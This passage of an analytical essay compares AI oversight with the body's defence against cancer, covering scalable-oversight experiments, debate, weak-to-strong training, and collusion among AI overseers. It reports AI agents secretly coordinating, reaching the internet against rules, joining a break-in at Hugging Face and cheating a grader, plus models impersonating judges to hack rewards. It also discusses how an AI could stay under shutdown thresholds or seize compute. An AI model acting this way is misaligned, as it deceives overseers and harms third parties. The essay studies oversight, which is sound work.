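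So the lesson holds for single copies, where mistakes do little harm, but holds less well for whole models. Overseers could strengthen it by making models easier to withdraw. A company that kept an older, well-tested model ready to take over the most important work could withdraw the current one on weaker evidence. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that developers hold safety methods in reserve in case the current ones stop working. But a spare model would be little use if it had the same fault as the one it replaced.

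### Face an opponent that starts afresh

Each ordinary cancer has to start again from a normal cell, and the seven-stage formula shows how much this helps the body. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year. Any one starting cell in a 50-year-old would then have about a 1 in 46 trillion risk of completing all seven changes in the coming year. A lineage that had inherited the first six changes would need only the last, so its risk would be 1 in 1,000.

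The benefit disappears when a lineage survives its host, as transmissible cancers do. Viruses also pass between hosts, and although they have no foresight, many have evolved ways to interfere with MHC class I display, as *NK Cell Development in Times of Innate Lymphoid Cell Diversity* notes. Malmberg and colleagues add that viruses tamper with almost every step of the process that puts protein fragments on a cell's surface. A weak opponent can therefore become good at evading a defence if its successes carry over from one host to the next.

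A trained AI model carries over even more reliably. Its weights are a file that anyone with access can copy exactly, so every copy has the same skills and tendencies. Cancers rarely pass between people, so each new body starts fresh, but overseers lack that advantage even against a weak AI.

Persistence doesn't ensure learning, though, because a copy with fixed weights that tries something and fails doesn't automatically pass the lesson on. Other copies would learn from the attempt only if developers used a record of it in training, if the copy left notes where others could read them, or if copies could share information while running, as some of OpenAI's agents could in July 2026. Overseers can limit these channels, but they can't expect copies to forget what training has already taught them.

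Overseers also have a lasting memory, which an individual body mostly lacks. A person's immune system remembers past infections, but most of that memory dies with the person. People can keep records indefinitely and apply them to new models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found three in which a model had reached real systems. SC Media wants evaluators to record each test, including the version that ran and its settings, so that anyone who later discovers a fault can work out which tests it affected.

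Overseers can also restart a model from exactly the same state as many times as they like. If they let nothing carry over between tests, the model starts afresh each time, while the overseers learn from every test. They don't need to be cleverer than the model to do this, but they do need to control its inputs, and models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. The original lesson fails for AI, but access to the model gives overseers a partial substitute.

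### Accept losses because other bodies survive

Evolution has never produced a perfect defence against cancer, but animals have survived because when cancer kills individual bodies, others with nearly the same genes live on. Some people in online forums use this to argue against a singleton, a single world authority that supporters want to be powerful enough to stop any group from ruining things for everyone else. They argue that a singleton would be like one gigantic organism, which might resist cancer better than any ordinary animal but would have no others to live on if it died. In their view, several independent groups with the same values would be safer, because some could survive if others failed.

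The strength of the argument depends on whether a failure in one group stays there. For example, a single authority might have a 1% chance of failing in a century, while ten groups each have a 5% chance. If the groups fail independently and each failure stays contained, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is about one in ten trillion. But if a failure in any group spreads to the rest, the chance of losing all ten is about 40%, and adding groups raises it because any of them could start the spread.

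With these figures, the ten groups are safer than the single authority only if fewer than about 2% of failures spread to everyone. Different figures would change this threshold, but it would stay low whenever there were many groups and each was much more likely to fail than the single authority.

Ordinary cancers meet this condition because they almost never spread between bodies, and even the few that do haven't yet wiped out a host species. One reply to the objection is therefore to keep groups apart, as quarantine does. This is hard with AI while computers everywhere share the same networks. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model published a malicious package on a public software registry, and outside computers downloaded and ran it. SC Media reports that the Hugging Face attack touched four accounts on four other services. Both cases show how quickly the effects of a mistake at one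 company can reach others, though neither involved a model spreading copies of itself.

Groups that look separate may also depend on the same supplier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had the same failure because they had hired the same testing firm, though an outsider might reasonably count the three rivals as independent. In the formula for barriers, each company would be a barrier and the firm would be part of *c*.

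Real independence can be useful, however. According to Gallagher and colleagues, Hugging Face couldn't rely on an American model to help it analyse the attack and fix the damage, so it used an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the same report, Daniel Remler, a former US State Department official, says that the other open models of similar coding ability are also Chinese. The incident shows that having alternatives is valuable, but it is weaker evidence that the world has enough of them, because these all came from one country.

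Competition may also make separate groups less careful. Dung and Mai think private AI companies are unlikely to accept a high safety tax because they might fall behind. The case for a single authority rests largely on this problem, since a company can slow down without falling behind if its rivals must slow down too. The forum argument doesn't solve the problem and only gives a reason to think that a single authority might be worse.

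Losing a society also differs morally from losing a body. An animal lineage can continue after individual animals die, but a policy that allowed some human groups to fail would accept the deaths or domination of everyone in them. Keeping several independent groups might still be wise as a last resort. It could preserve humanity after oversight failed, unless the AI could cross borders at will, but it would not help people oversee a stronger AI.

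### What access and limited supplies still allow

Many of the body's remaining advantages over cancer come from what it can reach and what it can supply. *A translational immunologist's perspective on mirror organism*, a set of slides by Khatri, lists the "special privileges" of the immune system: it has access to every organ, can move around the body, grows and shrinks as needed, keeps changing throughout life and has a memory. Khatri made the list for a discussion of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, but each privilege has a rough counterpart in AI oversight.

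The table covers these privileges, two design principles from *Towards Integrated Alignment* (defence at many points and safeguards against attacking healthy tissue), and two other features of the body's defence. The last column assumes an AI that plans at least as well as its overseers.

| Feature of the body's defence | Counterpart in AI oversight | Against an equal or stronger planner |
|---|---|---|
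| Cells display fragments of their own proteins | The AI's written reasoning | Fails, if the AI can write a convincing false account |
| Most cancers leave nothing to the next one | None, because weights persist | Fails, even with a weak AI |
| Defence at many points at once | Several different safeguards | Weakens, because the AI can look for a shared flaw |
| Safeguards against attacking healthy tissue | Limits on shutting down harmless systems | Weakens, because the AI can exploit the overseers' caution |
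| Change throughout life | Regular updates to monitors and rules | Weakens, if the AI changes faster than its overseers |
| Growth when needed | More computing power and more reviewers | Holds for computing power; weakens for human review |
| Access to every organ, and movement between them | The right to inspect every machine the AI uses | Holds on machines the overseers control; fails on others |
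| Memory | Records of past tests and incidents | Holds, if the AI can't alter the records |

Safeguards against false alarms can become a weakness, as when tumours exploit the immune system's restraint. AI overseers also need limits on when they intervene, since they can't keep shutting down useful systems without good reason. An AI that knew exactly what would trigger a shutdown could stop just short of it.

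The need for supplies is harder to plan around. Aktipis and colleagues point out that cells deep inside a large mass can't get enough oxygen and food by diffusion alone, so large bodies need transport systems such as blood vessels. Tumours have the same problem, and growing cancers typically solve it by causing new vessels to form. An AI similarly needs chips and electricity, and however well it plans, it can't run on a computer without power.

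Overseers can therefore control an AI's supplies without understanding or outwitting it. But they have to keep hold of those supplies, and the AI may find its own, as tumours can. It could break into other people's computers or persuade someone to pay for more computing power. A company that rations computing power on its own machines is well protected against the first few steps of such a plan, but it can no longer switch off the AI once it is running on machines that nobody is watching.

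## How does oversight fare in experiments as the overseen system grows stronger?

Overseers who want to use an AI's work, and not just be able to switch it off, have to judge whether that work is good. Scalable oversight refers to methods a weaker supervisor uses to try to judge or correct a stronger AI. No AI is yet better than people at everything, so researchers mostly test these methods by having weaker AI models oversee stronger ones.

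### What a gap in skill is worth

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between two unequal players, in which the overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent that is trying to get past it. The researchers had many AI models play each other in both roles and rated each model in each role with the Elo system from chess.

An Elo gap is a difference in rating that predicts how often one player beats another. If the opponent is *d* points ahead, the overseer's chance of winning is

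*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

When the overseer and the system are equally strong, *d* is 0 and the overseer's chance is one half. The chance falls to 24% at a gap of 200 points, to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, at 400 points, and to 1% at 800 points.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. To see how that skill depends on general ability, Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They propose that the relationship has three parts. Below some minimum of general ability, a player can't play the game at all, so a little more ability makes no difference, just as a slightly cleverer toddler would still lose every game of chess. Above the minimum, skill at the game rises linearly with general ability. It then levels off once a player has nothing left to learn, as in tic-tac-toe,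 where two perfect players always draw. If *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the levels of general ability at which the rise begins and ends, the game rating between them is *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁), where *E*₁ is the rating on the lower plateau and *α* is the number of game points gained per point of general ability.

The researchers first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 always wins. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the predicted shape, levelling off once the models had found the perfect strategy.

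The upper plateau helps overseers who can reach it, because their opponent then gains nothing from becoming cleverer. But most oversight is harder than counting to 21, and nobody knows where its upper plateau lies.

### Overseeing a strong system in several steps

The main experiments used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, while a third model narrates what happens.

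Engels and colleagues used the results to study nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that works, the stronger system becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the strongest. The capability gap at each step is smaller than if the first system oversaw the strongest directly, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

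Whether this helps depends on who has the advantage when both sides have the same general ability. Suppose the strongest system is 800 points above the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The table applies the Elo formula to an even game and to one where the overseer has an 800-point head start.

| Number of steps | Overseers' chance in an even game | Overseers' chance with a head start |
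|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 88% |

In the even game, the extra steps worsen the overseer's odds, because even a small gap at each step leaves it more likely to lose than to win. With the head start, dividing the gap leaves the overseer more likely to win every step, so nesting helps a great deal. Nested oversight can therefore help only when the task already favours the overseer.

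Engels and colleagues then estimated how often nested oversight would succeed in their four games at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each.

| Game | As overseers gain general ability | As opponents gain general ability | Nested success at 400 points (Engels and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Their skill rises, faster than the opponents' | Their skill rises | 13.5% |
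| Debate | Their skill rises | Little change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Their skill rises only slightly | Their skill rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Their skill rises | Little change | 9.4% |

Since the gap is the same in every row, the differences between rows must come from the design of the games. Debate has the highest rate, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. The slopes are better evidence that design matters. Extra ability helped overseers more than opponents in Mafia, and the reverse was true in Backdoor Code, so an overseer who could choose the task would be better off avoiding ones like Backdoor Code.

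Even in Backdoor Code, where stronger models were better at producing hidden flaws that worked, their working flaws were no more likely to escape the reviewer than those of weaker models. Engels and colleagues note that many of the flaws would have been obvious to a person. The reviewer could do much worse than these figures suggest against a model that learned to hide its work better.

The models in the experiments spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so the researchers made their estimates at 400 points by extending their fitted lines and assuming no plateau. They also studied each step on its own, but in a real chain one deceived overseer could pass its mistakes on to the next.

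It is also unclear how hard the opponents were trying. The researchers told the models to deceive or escape but didn't train them to, and one model often refused to play Wargames at all. The flat line for opponents in that game could mean that cleverness doesn't help an AI escape, or equally that the models were acting out much the same story whatever their ability. The researchers found in the transcripts that strong and weak models used similar strategies.

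Despite these faults, the study puts numbers on a question that people usually debate without them. Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators want a nuclear reactor's core to be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Oversight in the four games is nowhere near that reliable. If overseers had to pass such a test repeatedly and failed 10% of the time, they would have an even chance of losing control within about seven rounds. Cutting failures to 1% would extend this to about 69 rounds.

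### Can a weak teacher train a strong student?

Another approach is to have a weak supervisor train the stronger system, in the hope that the student learns what the teacher meant without copying its mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) traces this approach to Burns and colleagues, who in 2023 trained a GPT-4-level model using only the answers of a GPT-2-level model. The student outperformed its teacher and recovered a substantial fraction of the capability gap between the two models. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

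Researchers score the result by the performance gap recovered. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the student would get 90% after training on correct answers, the gap is 30 points. A student that reaches 75% after training on the teacher's answers has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5.

A student can beat its teacher partly because it already knows much of what it needs, and the teacher's answers only have to bring that out. Theorists have tried to explain when this works. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, earlier explanations gave the student some built-in advantage, such as a greater capacity to represent the task or training that stopped before it had absorbed the teacher's errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) is more pessimistic about brief training on a weak teacher's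 labels. It shows that, within its mathematical framework, the method doesn't reliably arrive at the right answer, because the student's original knowledge and the teacher's labels are both biased, and combining them doesn't generally remove the bias.

In 2026, Anthropic let AI agents work on the problem. *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a small test in which a model with about 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The AI agents then worked for another five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that there were nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, but according to its headline, the results "vanished in production".

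That disappointment fits a wider problem with the score, which nobody can calculate without knowing the correct answers. The agents had a server that evaluated their attempts. People overseeing an AI on questions they can't answer would have no such server, and a method that does well on one set of marked questions may not work elsewhere.

The student in these experiments also has no reason to resist. It may copy its teacher's mistakes, but it isn't pretending to have learned. A strong system that understood what its teacher wanted could give the right answers during training and behave differently later. A high gap-recovered score wouldn't rule that out.

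### Missing information and missing ability

Debate is meant for a less cooperative AI. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, on the theory that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If two equally strong AI systems argue opposite sides, each has a reason to expose the other's errors, and a weaker judge might be able to follow the argument even if it couldn't work out the answer alone.

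A judge can be weaker than the system it oversees in two ways, and early experiments mostly tested the easier one, a lack of information. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. The debaters could supply the missing information by quoting the passage. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training the debaters to win raised judges' accuracy by a further 4 percentage points. Training a single, unopposed adviser to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

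A judge who lacks ability can't tell which answer is right even with all the information in view. In 2024, Zachary Kenton's team tested weaker models as judges in mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from them, and found weak effects or none. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that hiding information is a poor substitute for a gap in ability. The body often struggles with cancer because it lacks information. For example, healthy mice rejected tumours once researchers had restored the tumours' display of protein fragments.

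Jiang and colleagues tried replacing argument with cooperation. Two AI advisers who disagreed on an expert-level question looked for the exact point of dispute, and either could change its position. The weaker judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. But they also show mathematically that when the advisers usually reach agreement, the result depends mostly on the advisers and hardly at all on the judge. If both settle on a wrong answer, the judge will probably accept it. The method is therefore useful for getting help from honest experts but does little to catch dishonest ones, and Jiang and colleagues state that they assume the advisers are reliable.

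Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which debate helps a judge who is less capable than the debaters. A strong model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and defended it. A copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and then a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. Debate raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The scores gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

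Whether debate helped depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge then checked what the critic said, rather than on the size of the capability gap. Debate helped when Gemini 3.1 Pro argued before Gemini 3 Flash, although Pro solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles working alone and Flash only 12.5%. It didn't help when gpt-oss-120B argued before gpt-oss-20B, although their solo scores on the coding problems were much closer, at 67.7% and 59.0%. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the debates they decided correctly. The gpt-oss judge did so in only 31% of such debates, and more often just summarised what each side had claimed.

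Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, especially since the three successes involved the most capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later post by the same team, says that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain threshold of capability. If that is right, a judge too weak to check anything gains nothing from a better critic, much like the lower plateau in the curve that Engels and colleagues drew.

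### When the stronger model learns what the judge will accept

These experiments tested models without further training. In practice, developers would use the judge's verdicts to train the stronger model. Much as in immunoediting, this training would select for answers that the judge accepts, whether they are right or only convincing.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as its judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself, and the model soon surpassed that rate. With no critic, the model then learned to cheat. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included text that impersonated the judge or another participant. Its rewards kept rising while its share of correct answers fell.

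Adding a critic largely prevented this. The researchers trained one model to both propose solutions and attack them, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain was only about two percentage points, but accuracy also held up as training went on. That matters more in practice, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

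Kenton and colleagues also widened the gap by stopping the judge from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge much easier to fool. Letting the proposer reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge, so better design made up for much of the lost ability, at least in this experiment. The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the critic often invented quotations and the proposer answered with capital letters and accusations.

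The result also depended on a rule about length. When critics could write as much as they liked, they won almost every time by overwhelming the judge with text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will likely produce players that fool the judge unless someone restricts them. AI persuaders likewise lost their lead over human debaters when they had to write at human speed and length, so in both cases the overseer did better by limiting what the AI could write.

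A smaller study found the same danger without any training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) generated up to 20 solutions to a coding problem and kept the one the judge rated highest. When there were more solutions to choose from, the judge was more likely to approve the chosen one, even though it was less likely to be correct. This no longer happened when a critic was added, but the study covered only ten problems.

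### Do people judge like weak models?

Nearly all of these judges were AI models standing in for people. Kenton and colleagues accept that their judge and the model it oversaw had similar designs and training, and that a gap between a person and a superhuman AI might lead to quite different failures. But they also argue that AI companies may use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case a weak model would be the actual judge rather than a stand-in for a person.

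*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges with weaker AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known areas of science and technology, and the experiments included 507 people. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either side, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

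The results were different with weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% when the researchers gave it no prior belief. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could have been chance, and Gemma-3-4b, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An experiment with AI judges can therefore understate how well debate works for people, and one with different AI judges might overstate it.

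The human result is modest, because guessing would have been right half the time. The people in this experiment also mostly lacked information. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft, and someone who wrongly believes that none ever flew can learn otherwise by reading a few sentences. It is harder to judge whether an unfamiliar proof is sound or whether a million lines of code are safe, and nobody in this experiment had to do that. Each side in a debate also had only three turns of at most 100 words, whereas an AI that worked against its overseers over months could choose which questions to be honest about.

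### Where a body would sit on the curve

We can put the body's contest with cancer roughly on the same Elo scale. About one cell in 150 trillion starts a cancer, which puts a single cell about 5,700 points behind its body. A person's cells together have a one-in-five chance of starting one, which puts them only about 240 points behind.

The difference between those two figures comes from the number of attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of AI agents, notes that independent attempts gain exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing power. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, all equally good on average, the first side will have the best attempt ten times out of 11, or about 91% of the time, which is the win rate for a 400-point lead. Cancers follow nearly the same rule while success stays rare, since ten times as many cells have about ten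 times the odds of success. A cell lineage can therefore make up a deficit of thousands of points without any of its cells becoming more capable.

In the carcinogen experiment, 58% of mice without lymphocytes developed tumours, compared with 19% of mice with them. Converting these rates to Elo gives two ratings for the overseer, and the rating with working lymphocytes is about 300 points higher against tumours of that kind.

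But these ratings only cover the vertical axis of the curve, skill at the contest itself. The horizontal axis needs a separate measure of general ability, and cells have no equivalent of Chatbot Arena. The cognitive light cone might provide one someday, but nobody has measured it for a series of cancers and compared it with how often each cancer wins. Researchers would also have to match many tumours with many bodies, as Engels and colleagues matched every overseer with every opponent. Tissue rejection makes this difficult in most animals, but inbred mice accept one another's tissue, so researchers could test a range of tumours against mice with stronger and weaker immune systems. Nobody seems to have done this to draw such a curve.

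If someone plotted cancers on this curve, they would probably all sit on the lower plateau, because a cell that regulates itself slightly better than another is still no better at outthinking an immune system. So even with a complete record of how bodies deal with cancer, we couldn't predict the rising part of the curve, where an opponent gains by being cleverer. The AI models had reached that part in two of the four games, Mafia and Backdoor Code.

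## Can many overseers together outmatch one stronger AI?

The overseers in most of these experiments worked alone or in a chain, whereas a body never relies on a single cell to stop a cancer. The forum post with the parable of the super-cell uses this difference when it pits a superintelligence against all of human civilisation. The post is hopeful because normal cells prevailed by organising themselves into bodies.

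Comparing the AI with civilisation is fair as long as we count both sides in full. The post notes that people who expect superintelligence often picture it as a country of geniuses in a data centre, so civilisation would face a population of AIs. Eight billion is also too high for the human side, much as 1.8 trillion was too high for the immune system, because very few people can inspect an advanced AI model, and fewer still could tell whether its hardest work was sound.

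The post's other answer, that a cancer cell is far more powerful than a normal one, also rests on confusing freedom from limits with foresight. A cancer cell escapes limits but gains no foresight, whereas a superintelligence would by definition have more foresight than its overseers.

The history is also less encouraging than it sounds. Cancers arise inside bodies, so the first bodies didn't form by defeating cancer cells that already existed. Cells had also been around for roughly three billion years before the first animals, and badly organised groups of cells could die out while others carried on, whereas people have much less time and only one civilisation. One reader of the post objected that cancers are stopped by a shortage of resources rather than by normal cells. The post's author partly agreed, but replied that bodies do catch many errors early and that medicine defeats some of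 the cancers they miss. Medicine is a good example of pooled effort, but doctors can plan and tumours can't, so it is no guide to a contest with an AI that plans better than its overseers.

The post expects people to fail to control a superintelligence. Anyone who uses its reply to defend oversight therefore has to explain how a group of overseers could beat something that none of them could beat alone.

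### Overseers as strong as the AI they watch

The immune system's killer T cells are individually no stronger than a tumour cell, and it usually takes several of them to kill one. Similarly, an AI's overseers could include other AI systems as capable as the one they watch. In nested oversight, each overseer is weaker than the system it oversees, but here there would be no capability gap. If each of seven equally capable overseers had an even chance of catching a dangerous act and they worked independently, all seven would miss it less than 1% of the time.

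Numbers could help weaker overseers too. If each tenfold increase in independent attempts is worth 400 Elo points, 1,000 attempts could make up a gap of 1,200 points. But this only works if the overseers can tell which attempt is best. They can easily check whether a password works, but it is much harder to tell which of 1,000 reviewers is right about a subtle flaw. The AI might also be able to run 1,000 copies of itself.

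AI systems can also help repair one another. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude acted as an automated researcher and tried to fix ten alignment failures in other models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). Claude worked on the models' post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. For all ten failures, it found methods that improved the models' scores without making them less capable.

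The researchers measured success by how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%. For example, a model that started at 60 out of 100 would reach 94 in the first case and 68 in the second.

The researchers also checked whether the fixes did more than teach a model to pass one test. The best methods worked on alignment tests that Claude hadn't seen and in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations in which someone tries to make a model misbehave. They also worked on a larger model, 4.5 times the size of the original according to Anthropic's paper and 4.7 times according to its summary.

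These results show that AI can speed up some of the overseers' work, but not that it can control a stronger opponent. Claude had scores to improve, as did the agents whose weak-to-strong results "vanished in production". It could try a method, see the score and try again, so part of its lead over the human researchers may come from having more attempts. The models it repaired also had no opportunity to resist. If a model hid its faults from every test, Claude would have no way to measure them.

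Using AI overseers also raises the problem of whether the overseers can be trusted. The body has this problem on a small scale, because immune cells can become cancerous too, as in lymphoma. AI systems that watch one another might also fail as overseers, and they could fail together.

### Could untrusted AI systems check one another?

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can use very capable AI systems without trusting each of them. He wrote the report at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, and defended the idea again in 2022. He has in mind what the institute called oracles, systems that answer questions rather than pursue goals of their own. He thinks it is easy to prevent such systems from colluding, so even superintelligent ones could work on problems including AI safety.

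*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later restatement of the argument, uses elementary game theory to examine what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligence. A small example shows how such reasoning can work. Suppose an AI proposes a harmful plan to a panel of other AI systems, and a single report from any of them will expose it. Each member independently has only a 5% chance of reporting the plan. A panel of 14 will then stay silent slightly less than half the time. If the AI would lose as much from exposure as it would gain from success, collusion is already a losing bet. A panel of 100 will stay silent about 0.6% of the time.

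No member of this panel is trustworthy, since each would let the plan through 19 times out of 20. The panel still works because a single report to an overseer is enough to expose a conspiracy.

A panel that acts on a single report will also raise many false alarms. If each of the 100 members wrongly objects to 1% of harmless plans, the panel will block about 63% of them. The body avoids a similar problem partly because one misdirected T cell rarely kills a healthy cell. If the panel acted only after at least three reports, it would block only about 8% of harmless plans and still stop about 88% of harmful ones.

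Drexler's critics argued online that people have little hope of stopping 20 superintelligent systems from cooperating if all 20 would gain by it. His side replied that nobody should dismiss a promising approach on such general grounds without something close to a proof, which the critics didn't have. The critics accepted that in some possible group of 20, one system would defect, but they doubted that this would help people much. That doubt is reasonable, because a defector's report only helps if people can check it, and a clever conspirator could hide a true report among many false ones.

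Another participant in the discussion thought that careful design and large groups could make collusion very unlikely, but that two unconstrained systems debating each other would almost certainly collude once they were capable enough. If so, having two copies of one model debate each other, as several scalable oversight experiments have done, would be among the worst ways to oversee a superintelligence.

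The panel's effectiveness depends heavily on its members deciding independently. If all 100 are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance that they all stay silent is 95%, the same as for one member. This is true even if they never communicate.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

Different AI models can also fail together if they have the same blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this happens and how it affects AI systems that judge or teach one another.

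Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Suppose two models each get 90% of questions right and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match 82% of the time by chance. An older measure of similarity therefore looks only at the agreement beyond chance:

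similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the results of these two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they match completely. Goel and colleagues refined this measure into CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence in each answer.

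The researchers first asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because better models tend to resemble one another. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

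In one case, a large Qwen model judging two other models rated the weaker one higher. It judged that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Similarity also made models less useful as teachers. In weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. Goel and colleagues estimate that it could have reached 89.2% if the students had made full use of the knowledge that only their teachers had. A weak overseer can therefore help train a stronger AI, provided it knows things the AI doesn't.

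The most worrying result is that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with others in its group, leaving out pairs from the same developer. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which also seemed to hold for models with an unusual design. So an overseer model from a rival company may be less independent than it appears.

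Correlated errors could limit the accuracy of a large group. Suppose *n* overseers each score a piece of work, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. By a standard result from statistics, their average score is only as accurate as the average from *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) overseers whose errors are unrelated.

| Number of overseers | Equivalent number of independent overseers if *ρ* = 0.1 | Equivalent number if *ρ* = 0.5 |
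|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

A thousand overseers are worth no more than two independent ones if their correlation is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.1. Replacing some of them with less similar overseers would therefore help far more than adding thousands of the same kind. CAPA isn't the same quantity as *ρ*, so we can't get *ρ* for real AI overseers from the study.

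The study covers models from around 2024 and measures similarity only with multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlations and didn't prove that similarity causes poor judgement. More capable models make fewer mistakes overall, which partly makes up for the greater overlap in their mistakes. But the remaining mistakes are the ones a panel of similar models is most likely to miss, and an AI trained to satisfy that panel might learn to exploit them.

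### How isolated agents joined forces

AI systems can make correlated mistakes without cooperating, but sometimes they also cooperate. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

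OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training in May, when an agent first left a note for others on a shared internal service. Late that month an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. In early July the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, but the people leading the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. The tests resumed on 7 July.

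The next day, an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new board by posting a request for help. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that agents posted over 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. The agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and set rules for managing shared tools. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

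Most of them were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they expected the automated grader to reject answers obtained that way. They looked for information about the grader, which some thought they might find at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had got its answer, so the break-in didn't help them.

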